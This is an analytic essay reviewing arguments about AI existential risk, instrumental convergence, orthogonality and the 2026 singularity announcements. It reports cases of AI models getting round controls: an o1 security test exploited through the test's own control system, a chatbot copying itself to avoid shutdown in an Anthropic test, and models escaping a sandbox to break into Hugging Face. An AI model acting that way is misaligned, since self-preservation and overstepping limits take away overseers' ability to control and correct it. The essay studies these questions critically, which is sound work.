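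The law of comparative advantage assumes that both countries continue to exist and keep their land, so it doesn't show that Freedonia gains more from trading with Sylvania than from taking it over. Horses could still pull carts after cars became common, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate, and many owners had them slaughtered. Trade would save people only if they could use their sunlight to make something the machine valued more than what it could make with the same light.

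### An agent that stops early or cares a little

All this is about an agent that always wants more and cares nothing for people. A machine with a limited goal, such as making a million paperclips, might use a few gigawatts and then stop. Yudkowsky gives several reasons not to rely on this:

- Hard problems such as curing cancer take persistence, and companies earn more from machines that solve hard problems. If one company built an easygoing machine and stopped there, another would go further.
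- An easygoing machine might build a more ambitious one to do its work.
- If training gives a machine a hundred different goals, at least one of them is likely to be a goal for which more energy always helps.

The first reason is the strongest, because it requires only that companies want to make money. If they do, machines are likely to become more persistent, though a persistent machine can still have a goal that it can finish. The second reason describes only a possibility. An agent with a modest goal could enlist ambitious helpers to achieve it, but doing the task itself would be less trouble. The third is a guess about what training produces.

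A limited goal is also harder to specify than it sounds. A machine that has to be as sure as possible that it has made a million paperclips can keep counting them for ever, because each recount makes it slightly surer.

As evidence of persistence, Yudkowsky cites a security test of o1, an OpenAI model. The model was supposed to break into software and retrieve a hidden text, but the software had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found the test's own badly protected control system, and used it to start a new copy of the software with a command that printed the text. The model was resourceful in a task with a definite end, but this does not show that it wanted unlimited resources. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised. These incidents show that agents can use forbidden means to complete a task, but not that they have a drive for power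 or survival.

An agent that cared about people even slightly might spare the sunlight, depending on how it divided energy among its concerns. Suppose a machine gives each concern a share of its energy in proportion to how much that concern matters to it. If people make up one billionth of its concerns, they get one billionth of its energy, which is more than twice what it would give up by letting sunlight reach Earth. But suppose instead that the machine maximizes its total points, getting 1 point for each unit of energy it spends on paperclips and 0.9 for each unit it spends on people. It would spend nothing on people, despite caring about them nearly as much as paperclips, because each unit spent on paperclips always adds more points.

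It also matters what exactly the machine cares about, since a collector can love butterflies and still keep them on pins. A machine that cared about people in the right way would need little energy to keep them alive. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Pinker and LeCun give reasons to doubt that machines will be hostile, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only that they be indifferent.

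### Whether intelligence includes wisdom about goals

Müller and Cannon claim that the argument for a catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

A common argument that AI threatens human survival has two premises: AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. In "Existential risk from AI and orthogonality: Can we have it both ways?", Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think both premises are true if "intelligence" is read differently in each. In the first it means general intelligence, which is the human kind but more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good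 means to a given goal. Humans can also think about whether their goals are worth having. If a superintelligence can do everything people can, it should be able to do this too, and it might give up a goal such as making paperclips.

They imagine a Go program advanced enough to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why such a program would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They argue that a program that only searches for good moves is harmless because it never thinks beyond the board. But a program that can think about its power supply is already considering the wider situation, and they see no principled reason why it wouldn't go on to consider its own goal.

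Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the whole argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that the Go program could consider the thought that killing everyone is bad, but considering a thought is different from accepting it. A more intelligent being, for example, is less likely to believe that the Moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it is also false that killing people is bad in itself, and the program's intelligence would help it to recognise this.

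He also explains why a machine would seldom change its final goal. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser considers making the protection of ecosystems its goal instead. It can only compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would lead to. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. One exception is if a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal, and offers to maintain 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then agree because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

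The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't recognize that ecosystems are more valuable than paperclips and change its goal for that reason. Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been simply to make paperclips. He admits that this is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

Häggström thinks Müller and Cannon would be right if three disputed claims in ethics were all true: objective moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and an agent that knows them will act on them. Even then, people might not be safe. Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality demands as much pleasure as possible. A machine that followed this morality might turn all matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

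Häggström makes the stronger argument here. Müller and Cannon observe that humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and they expect a superintelligence to do the same. It would be able to by definition, but it could understand other goals without adopting them, just as a scholar can understand a religion perfectly without joining it. Expecting reflection to change the machine's goals, without further argument, assumes that its motives work like human ones. However, Häggström's own machine, with a single goal that it understands perfectly, may be just as unrealistic. He doubts that people have final goals, and a machine with conflicting aims would have to choose between them somehow.

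### Goals picked at random

If nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, it is hard to predict which means it would choose. Gallow tests Bostrom's list by imagining an agent called Sia who desires each possible outcome to a random degree. No outcome is expected to be better than another, and how much she likes one is independent of how much she likes the rest.

Given any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. With more options or several decisions in a row, however, Gallow finds three kinds of bias:

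- She is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. A gamble averages over good and bad outcomes, so it is less often the best option (or the worst).
- She tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or first take a pill that makes her choose *a*. The pill leads to only one outcome, *a* with changed desires, while keeping her desires leaves her free to choose between two. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the one she likes best, she refuses the pill two times out of three.
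- She tends to choose what gives her more choices later. If she sees ten prizes one at a time and has to take the last if she refuses the others, the first is her favourite only one time in ten. She refuses it the other nine times.

Gallow does not find a general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or better thinking. For example, wanting more choices is not the same as wanting to live. Suppose that Sia, an artificial agent, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time she survives. If the game has at most five rounds, five of her six possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so she will probably play if she is equally likely to choose any plan.

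Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have but not worth the trouble of getting, a distinction people often miss. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one. Advocates of convergence might answer that getting rich would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that what counts as a drawback depends on what an agent wants, so this answer assumes something about Sia's desires and may project human ones onto her. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the related question of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means making success more likely, a bigger computer would not promote the goal of a robot that is already certain to deliver the coffee.

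The weak point in Gallow's analysis is its assumption that Sia's desires are random. Sia might love a world with a million paperclips, hate one with a million and one, and love one with a million and two. Like the No Free Lunch theorem, the analysis is much less applicable where there are regular patterns, and the goals that engineers try to give machines have such patterns. If a machine's goal is to get more of something, such as paperclips, profit or proofs, more energy and computing power will often help.

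Gallow's results still count against the claim that rationality alone makes almost any intelligent agent dangerous. He concludes that they at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. He also concludes that researchers need to investigate which desires AI systems are likely to have, if any.

### Whether goals can stay fixed

Gallow and Häggström both expect a machine to protect its goals, at least in many situations. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require this. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. For example, a woman who stops wanting to cycle across France isn't irrational to stop training.

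This is a good point about what happens after the change, but it is less convincing about the moment before. If she still wants to cycle across France, she has a reason not to take a drug that would remove the wish. The argument works best for changes that an agent doesn't choose, such as retraining by its developers.

The philosopher Nick Land considers it a human prejudice to think that goals stay fixed as intelligence grows. One reason to take this seriously is that learning can destroy a goal. A child who wants to please Father Christmas can't keep that goal after learning that he doesn't exist. She may decide to please her parents instead, or to be kind in general, but the old goal doesn't determine which. A machine that became vastly more intelligent might discover that some of its goals rested on equally mistaken beliefs about the world.

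The charge of prejudice is odd in one respect, because human goals are not especially fixed. Häggström notes that people try out one aim in life after another and are easily influenced by those around them. An agent with one permanent goal looks less like a person than like a tool, which exists to serve its maker's purpose. Paperclips, for example, matter only because people have papers, so thinking of a superintelligence as a tool could be a human prejudice of another kind.

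Häggström pictures an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals, and asks where such paths can end. They can end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but they all end at the true morality if the three claims about morality are true. They might also end at one of a limited number of points, or never settle. He doesn't say which is correct, and we seem unlikely to find out by reasoning alone.

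Even if Land is right, people would not be much safer. Among competing machines, those that came to value their own growth might outgrow those that kept making paperclips, and the growth-seeking machines would have just as much use for the sunlight. If machines' goals could change, it would also be harder for people to build a machine that cared about them and be confident that it would keep caring.

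### Motives learned from human writing

Most of these arguments treat a machine as a mind that could want anything. Language models are a special case because they learned from human writing. To predict how a letter from a jealous husband continues, a model has to capture some of how jealous people behave. People who expect human-like behaviour from a language model are therefore partly inferring it from how engineers made the model, which they could not do with a chess program. That training is still weak evidence that the model feels anything.

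The same writing contains many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a story that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told about a chatbot facing shutdown. He concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". He had based the story on a paragraph in a document from Anthropic about its Claude 4 models. But the researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then gave it an email saying that the company was shutting it down to abandon that aim, and explaining how it might copy itself to a new server.

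There are at least three possible explanations when a chatbot copies itself in such a test. It may have followed the instruction to pursue its aim at all costs, as instrumental convergence predicts. It may have continued a familiar kind of story. Or it may have learned something like a wish to survive from people who have one. When the magazine questioned him, Hinton gave the instrumental explanation, that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will realise what it needs to achieve its aims. That explanation doesn't require the chatbot to have a humanlike wish to survive.

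If machines can pick up motives from human writing, they can pick up good ones too. Pinker argues that machines have no evolved cruelty, and Bostrom that they have no evolved loyalty. Both arguments are weaker for a system that has learned from people, who are capable of cruelty and loyalty. Such a system might care about people a little, perhaps enough to leave them some sunlight, or it might only have learned how caring people write.

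Researchers could test some of these explanations by removing the instruction that nothing else matters, giving the chatbot a trivial task, or describing the shutdown in a way that doesn't resemble a film. If the chatbot then stopped copying itself, the instruction or the story would be the better explanation. If it kept copying itself across many situations, even when this made its task harder, Hinton's comparison with people would be more convincing.

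## How the singularity is announced and argued for in public

Hinton's story reached many people who will never read the document behind it. Similarly, most people hear about the singularity from company executives rather than from Good or Vinge. In 2026, three of those executives said the singularity had begun or was near.

### The announcements of 2026

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, spoke first. On 7 January, as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, LaPresse (2026) reported that he had said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity". By 31 January he sounded slightly more cautious, describing Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another, as "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026).

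Demis Hassabis followed in May, closing his keynote at Google's I/O conference by saying humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He thought AGI was possible within five years and expected it to be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed".

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on 25 July. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Musk repeated his claim at about the same time. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes him as saying, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity."

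Vinge's singularity requires machines more intelligent than people, a rapid acceleration of progress driven by those machines, and a point at which people's models of the future fail. Hassabis's remark about foothills is compatible with this, because it places the present before the singularity. Part of his forecast will be tested in the next five years.

Musk's evidence falls short of the definition, because machines have been superhuman at some things since the first computers did arithmetic. His forecasting record also gives little reason to take his word for the rest. Electrek (2026) notes that in 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. By his own timetable, AGI might still have been months away when he announced the singularity, which is supposed to come after AGI.

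Altman had described a gradual version a year earlier, in a blog post called "The Gentle Singularity". Fortune (2025) quotes his forecast that systems able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. On the podcast he said the singularity would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". Altman gives a timetable and promises a happy outcome, so he still trusts his models of the future and is hardly describing a singularity in Vinge's sense. His usage is closer to what Chalmers calls the loose sense, ever faster technological change.

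In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out that on the gradual version of the singularity, people could treat each new AI ability as another sign that it has arrived. Altman would have to say what would show that he was wrong.

### Four replies

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, argue that current systems lack both repeated self-improvement and greater-than-human intelligence, which they take to be the two features of a singularity. A model's parameters stop changing once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. Models help to improve AI, for example by generating training data and writing code, but people start each round of training.

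The frozen parameters matter less than Riemer and Peter suggest. Good's argument requires a machine that can design a better machine, which it could do without changing itself. Their point about who starts each round is stronger, because people still control a process that stops whenever they do. But it describes the situation in the summer of 2026, which some researchers are trying to change. Axios reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several colleagues are leaving to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to speed up machine-learning research and eventually automate it.

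Riemer and Peter also make the familiar argument that intelligence has many dimensions. They say there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", and that the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute". If so, the claim that machines have surpassed people is meaningless rather than false. But they also say that today's systems fail to exceed human intelligence, which treats the claim as false. They would be more consistent if they said only that the systems are ahead at some tasks and behind at others.

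They call the tendency to see a mind behind fluent text "anthropomorphic seduction", and think it makes a security failure sound like an awakening. In their view, the models were only trying to solve the test they had been given and found a security gap. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group made a similar point to Quiroz-Gutierrez. He accepts that losing control of an AI would be part of a singularity, but says the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. Vinge's definition doesn't require this, and a machine could surpass people while pursuing a goal they had given it. Jackson's better evidence is that OpenAI was able to shut the models down.

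In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, nobody announcing the singularity has defined it. This is slightly unfair to Musk, who according to LaPresse called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". Marcus also points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. That is evidence against claims about what AI can do in offices, but an intelligence explosion depends on what it can do in AI research. His more relevant point is that people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", and that greed is the main reason they don't. An advocate could answer that if greed always stops people from shutting AI off, being able to do so gives them little control in practice.

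Nick Bostrom also compares the singularity to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports his comment to Business Insider that someone falling in crosses the horizon without noticing, although it cuts them off from the rest of the universe for ever. He sees the "first stirrings" of machines improving themselves, but current models don't keep learning, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

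If Bostrom's comparison is right, neither the ordinariness of daily life nor Altman's feeling that "this is the moment" is evidence about whether Altman is right. Musk's use of the comparison undermines his own announcement, since nobody could tell by looking around that they had crossed the horizon. Physicists can calculate roughly where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

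### A straight line through history

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed to have found the singularity in the historical record. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. One chart in the book plots turning points from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each one happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal steps multiply the time by the same factor. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, as if history had been speeding up at a regular rate for billions of years.

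A straight line on such a chart is easy to produce. Suppose that somebody chooses one milestone from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million, and so on. The gap between the first two is 900 million years, the next gap is 90 million, and the one after that 9 million. Each gap is nine tenths of the age of the milestone that begins it:

gap = 0.9 × age, so log(gap) = log(age) + log(0.9)

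This is the equation of a straight line with a slope of 1. Anyone who chooses one event for each power of ten will get this line, and it will converge on their own date. The table shows the last few milestones for two people who choose events this way.

| Age of the milestone | Someone choosing in 1500 | Someone choosing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 500 | 1026 |
| 100 years | 1400 | 1926 |
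| 10 years | 1490 | 2016 |
| 1 year | 1499 | 2025 |
| Date on which the series converges | 1500 | 2026 |

Real lists usually stop a little earlier, which puts the date of convergence in the near future. If the last gaps are 100, 50 and 25 years and the last milestone dates from 1975, the remaining gaps of 12.5 years, 6.25 years and so on add up to 25 years, and the series converges in 2000. A list with the same pattern that ended in 1875 would converge in 1900. Since most people continue their lists almost to their own time, they will nearly always find that the predicted event is due soon.

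People have an obvious reason to choose milestones this way, since they remember recent events in more detail. The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled many of the dates Kurzweil used, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber have both raised this objection. Schmidhuber's own list converged on about 2040. He then suggested that the pattern might come from how memory works, because both individuals and history books give about the same amount of space to ever longer periods as they go further back. A textbook, for example, may spend one chapter on the past twenty years and another on the whole Bronze Age.

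Kurzweil replied that he had not chosen the milestones himself. He plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and found the same trend. This is a good answer to the suspicion that he picked events to suit his theory, but it doesn't answer the objection about memory. The compilers all lived at about the same time, so they would all tend to give recent events more weight.

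In 2018 the social scientist Andrey Korotayev reanalysed the figures by fitting a hyperbola, a curve on which the rate of milestones equals a constant divided by the time left until some final date. The best-fitting final date was 2029 for the series Kurzweil had relied on and 2027 for another series, which the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled separately. The dates are strikingly close, but the memory objection would also lead one to expect this, because both compilers worked around the turn of the century and ended their lists in the 1990s. Korotayev thinks that change will stop accelerating in the late 2020s and then slow down, rather than become infinitely fast.

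Population counts avoid the problem of memory, because nobody has to decide which people were important. Thorstad notes that world population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and that a famous 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. A rough version of such a model divides 200 billion by the number of years left until 2027. It gives 1.6 billion for 1900 and 3.8 billion for 1975, both close to the real figures, but nearly 29 billion for 2020, when the population was under 8 billion. History therefore did accelerate in one respect that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of milestones, but that acceleration ended decades before the date for which the model projected an infinite population.

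The memory objection therefore removes most of the chart's value as evidence, though progress may still have accelerated. Researchers could test the objection by collecting lists of turning points written in 1700 or 1850 and checking whether they converge on dates just after they were written.

### Living at a special time

The writer Freddie deBoer makes a more general charge of self-centredness. Copernicus taught astronomers not to assume that the Earth was at the centre of the universe, and deBoer thinks people should likewise not assume that they live at the centre of history. He calls this the temporal Copernican principle. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes his calculation at length:

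1. People have existed for about 250,000 years and might last another 50,000, which makes 300,000 years in all.
2. A long life lasts about 100 years, or 0.33% of that time. (Alexander points out that it's really 0.033%.)
3. So the chance that the most important period in history falls within a given person's life is tiny.
4. People also have psychological reasons to exaggerate the importance of their own time.

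Alexander replies that the third step assumes that important events are spread evenly over the calendar. This is true of asteroid strikes, but a new weapon was far more likely to appear in the 20th century than in a century of the Stone Age. In 1983 a false alarm in a Soviet early-warning system might have led to nuclear war. That was probably the closest people had come to destroying themselves in 300,000 years, and it happened in deBoer's lifetime. Alexander distinguishes three ways in which events can be spread:

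| How the events are spread | Example | Share that falls within one present-day lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the years | Asteroid strikes | 0.03% |
| Evenly over all the people who ever live | Great playwrights | About 7% |
| Evenly over technical and economic progress | Important inventions | About 15% |

The 7% is the share of all people ever born who are alive today. The 15% is a rough guess based on economic growth. World output has risen from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year in deBoer's lifetime, so two thirds of all the growth in history happened in that time. Alexander thinks proportional growth is a better guide, because a rise in the harvest from 10 bushels to 100 matters more than one from 10,000 to 10,100. By that measure, deBoer's share falls to about 20%, and a measure of productivity gives 15%.

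Alexander then borrows a definition from the economist Robin Hanson, who counts as a singularity any change as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Two such changes have happened so far. If each had a 15% chance of falling within a given modern lifetime, the chance of seeing one is about 30%. (Strictly, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%.)

This is a good reply to deBoer's arithmetic, but 30% is not the probability of a singularity in Vinge's sense, because a change as large as the Industrial Revolution could happen without any machine surpassing people. The figure also depends on which events count as revolutions. Adding writing, printing and electricity would make five instead of two and raise the chance of seeing one to about 56%. The memory objection to Kurzweil's chart applies equally to this choice of events.

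Alexander doesn't treat his figure as decisive. He says the chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. In the same way, evidence about AI can outweigh any estimate based on the calendar. DeBoer's remark about psychology is still relevant, because people who want their own time to be important may see evidence for it that isn't there.

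### Whether the growth would continue

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines might come close to the human level. He objects to the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times greater than a person's. He doesn't accuse anybody of self-centredness, and his objections don't depend on human intelligence being the unit of measurement.

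Even rapid growth may be too slow for an explosion. Something that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and something that doubles every two years takes twenty. Bostrom's model is far more extreme. In it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it:

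- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. Machines would have to fish in the same pond.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine tenths of the work can go infinitely fast and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Factories, mines and power stations take time to build however clever the designer is.
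- Resources and the laws of physics set limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and it is hard to make them much smaller.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

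Bostrom's model has a simple form:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of good design work put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that work each further gain requires. Suppose the machine does the design work itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to *I*, which means it grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to *I*² and becomes infinite in a finite time.

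To justify falling recalcitrance, Bostrom imagines a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort, and says that this is roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, since the research needed to double the number of transistors on a chip increased eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person, helped to produce the computer. Thorstad rejects this evidence because it is a single case from the very beginning of the field, when good ideas were easier to find.

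The eighteenfold increase weakens the case for a singularity less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so each needed only about 14% more research than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the research going into the next, each would have taken only 57% as long as the last (1.14 divided by 2), and progress would have exploded. This didn't happen because better chips don't do the research by themselves. The fishing argument therefore also needs Thorstad's claim that more computing power brings much smaller gains in the ability to do research.

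His evidence for that claim depends partly on the choice of scale. He cites a survey which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, among other measures. But in chess, each gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially when measured by odds. Thorstad invites defenders of the singularity to produce a measure that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizons, which have been doubling every few months, are an obvious candidate, though neither minutes of human work nor rating points are units of intelligence.

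The bottleneck argument avoids this difficulty because it is about time and doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence. Suppose a round of AI research takes twelve months. People spend nine of them thinking and programming, and three waiting for chips and training runs. A machine that did the thinking and programming instantly would cut the round to three months. That would be a great change, but further gains in intelligence would hardly shorten the round unless they also reduced the waiting.

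Thorstad says his reasons put the burden of proof on advocates of the singularity, though they don't show that a singularity is physically impossible. He notes that some recent arguments for catastrophe from AI don't rely on an intelligence explosion. He thinks these arguments need more support to show that slower and weaker machines could destroy humanity, partly because people would have more time to react.

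### Superintelligence as politics

Other critics focus more on the effects of talk about the singularity than on whether it will happen. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for Noema, O'Sullivan, a digital humanities lecturer at University College Cork, calls the prophecy "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that executives who warn of a dangerous superintelligence while racing to build it make themselves seem indispensable. Their story, he says, justifies enormous investment and makes ordinary business rules look trivial next to the survival of humanity. Meanwhile, people pay less attention to present harms, such as warehouse software that tracks workers' breaks and the trauma of people paid to look at violent images so that AI systems can learn to filter them.

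He notes that forecasters have repeatedly placed human-level AI about twenty years ahead. He thinks this is near enough to attract money and far enough away to postpone accountability. The 2026 announcements don't fit this part of his account, because Musk and Altman said that the singularity had arrived. He also says that companies use the story to avoid regulation, yet he complains that an American executive order put its strictest duties on the companies with the largest models, so any such strategy partly failed.

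Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for similar problems in academic work. In September 2024 they searched two large databases for papers on the risk that AI might wipe out humanity or escape human control, and read the 81 that met their criteria. They found that many define AI by competition with humans. A considerable number also bring in consciousness or sentience without evidence that machines could have either. One of these assumes that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Hardly any of the 81 discuss the chips, money and political decisions that AI requires. Bareis and colleagues also object to precise-looking probabilities of disaster, which they think make guesses seem authoritative.

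The paper about mortality is a clear case of anthropomorphism, since it ascribes a human fear to machines without evidence. But Bareis and colleagues also treat contests between humans and machines as a sign of anthropomorphism, though comparing a chess program's results with a champion's doesn't ascribe any human trait to the program. They mostly report their findings as "many" or "almost no" papers rather than giving counts, so it is hard to judge how common each fault is. They acknowledge that the databases leave out much of the debate and that critics seem to publish elsewhere.

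In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman". She reports a 2023 exchange with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns of losing control to it. Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor asked how a machine without empathy or self-reflection could be superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Bengio asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. She concluded that their disagreement was more about people than about AI.

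Her argument runs like this:

1. "Superhuman" means human, but more so. Superman loves and grieves as people do, and more deeply. Nobody talks of superhuman aeroplanes or superhuman cheetahs, although both are faster than any runner.
2. AI systems lack feeling, hope and care.
3. So anyone who calls them superhuman implies that those qualities are not an essential part of being human, and that people are only machines for completing tasks.
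4. People who accept this will come to value themselves and one another by their output.

The first step is not quite right about usage, because people do speak of superhuman strength and of programs that are superhuman at chess. Such phrases refer to a particular ability and imply nothing about the rest of human life, just as saying that a car is faster than any person doesn't imply that people are only runners. Bengio's definition likewise compares performance on tasks, and he could hold it while believing that a parent playing with a child is doing something far more important than a task.

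Vallor has a better case against the bare phrase "superhuman AI", which suggests a being greater than a person in every way that matters when no specific ability is named. OpenAI's definition of AGI invites the same misunderstanding by letting economically valuable work stand for intelligence as a whole. Finally, Vallor predicts that talk of superhuman AI will lead people to think less of human abilities that nobody pays for. She relies mainly on experience, such as audiences who hear that ChatGPT only generates expected patterns of words and reply, "But so are we." A survey could test her prediction. As Vallor says, people can argue for strict control of dangerous AI without calling it superhuman.

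### Whom a claim serves and whether it is true

O'Sullivan thinks that who gains when people expect AGI matters more than whether it will arrive. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other, so AGI may still arrive even if some people gain from the expectation that it will.

An announcement that the singularity has begun is weaker evidence when the speaker gains from making it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that it has begun. A disinterested expert would announce it 90% of the time if it had begun and 10% of the time if it hadn't, so her announcement should raise the estimate to 50%. An executive who gains from the news might announce it 90% of the time if it had begun and 60% of the time if it hadn't, so his announcement should raise the estimate only to about 14%. That is still an increase, so his interest doesn't make the announcement evidence that he is wrong.

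This matters most where outsiders have to rely on a company's word, for example about a model it has not released. It matters much less for published arguments such as Good's, because anyone can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whoever gains from it.

Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to language models, so it would benefit if people came to see those models as a dead end. But a person's interests do not always predict their opinion. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips on which most AI runs, yet according to The Week he dismisses talk of the singularity as "made up".

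Several of the political critics' points still hold whether or not the singularity is coming. Legislators have limited time, and hours they spend on extinction can't go to warehouse software. Some of that time may be well spent, but legislators have to compare the two problems to decide how much, and dramatic language makes that harder. Bareis and colleagues also found that discussions of the singularity rarely mention chips and electricity, and they name Thorstad as one of the few exceptions. This omission is a flaw in the arguments themselves, not just in their politics, because a forecast of explosive growth that leaves out the resources it would consume doesn't account for bottlenecks.

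O'Sullivan also asks who gets to decide what kinds of intelligence people build. He thinks citizens don't need to understand how crime-prediction software works to judge whether the police should use it, just as they don't need to be able to build an engine to debate transport policy. He presents the question of who decides as an alternative to worrying about superintelligence, but if Altman is right about the current situation, that question becomes more urgent.

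## What counts as objective

Critics who call the human standard parochial usually want an objective one instead, but people use "objective" in at least four senses:

- Independent of any mind. The Moon had craters before anyone existed to see them.
- The same from every standpoint. Whether a tree is to the left of a house depends on where the observer stands, but whether it is north of the house doesn't.
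- Settled by a procedure that different observers can follow. Any two teachers with the same answer key will give a multiple-choice test the same mark.
- Free of anyone's interests. A referee whose brother plays for one of the teams isn't objective in this sense, even if all his decisions are correct.

A measure can be objective in one sense and not in another. The scoring program for ARC-AGI-3 gives the same scores whoever runs it, but its designers chose to square the ratio of moves, and another choice could have ranked the machines differently.

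Philosophers of science make finer distinctions. Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, describes eight senses, grouped by what someone would examine to find out whether a claim deserves the label:

| What to examine | Senses of "objective" |
|---|---|
| How people deal with the world | Manipulable: people can reliably use the thing to do something else. Convergent: independent methods give the same result. |
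| How one person reasons | Detached: wishes don't replace evidence. Value-free: values play no part at all. Value-neutral: the person takes a balanced position among reasonable values. |
| How a group reaches agreement | Procedural: the outcome is the same whoever follows the rules. Concordant: competent observers agree. Interactive: they agree after criticising one another's reasons. |

Douglas argues that none of these senses reduces to another. A scientist who doesn't want a particular result can still misread her instruments, and a rule that everyone applies the same way can have somebody's values built into it. Douglas would drop only the value-free sense, because scientists need values to decide which errors would be worse.

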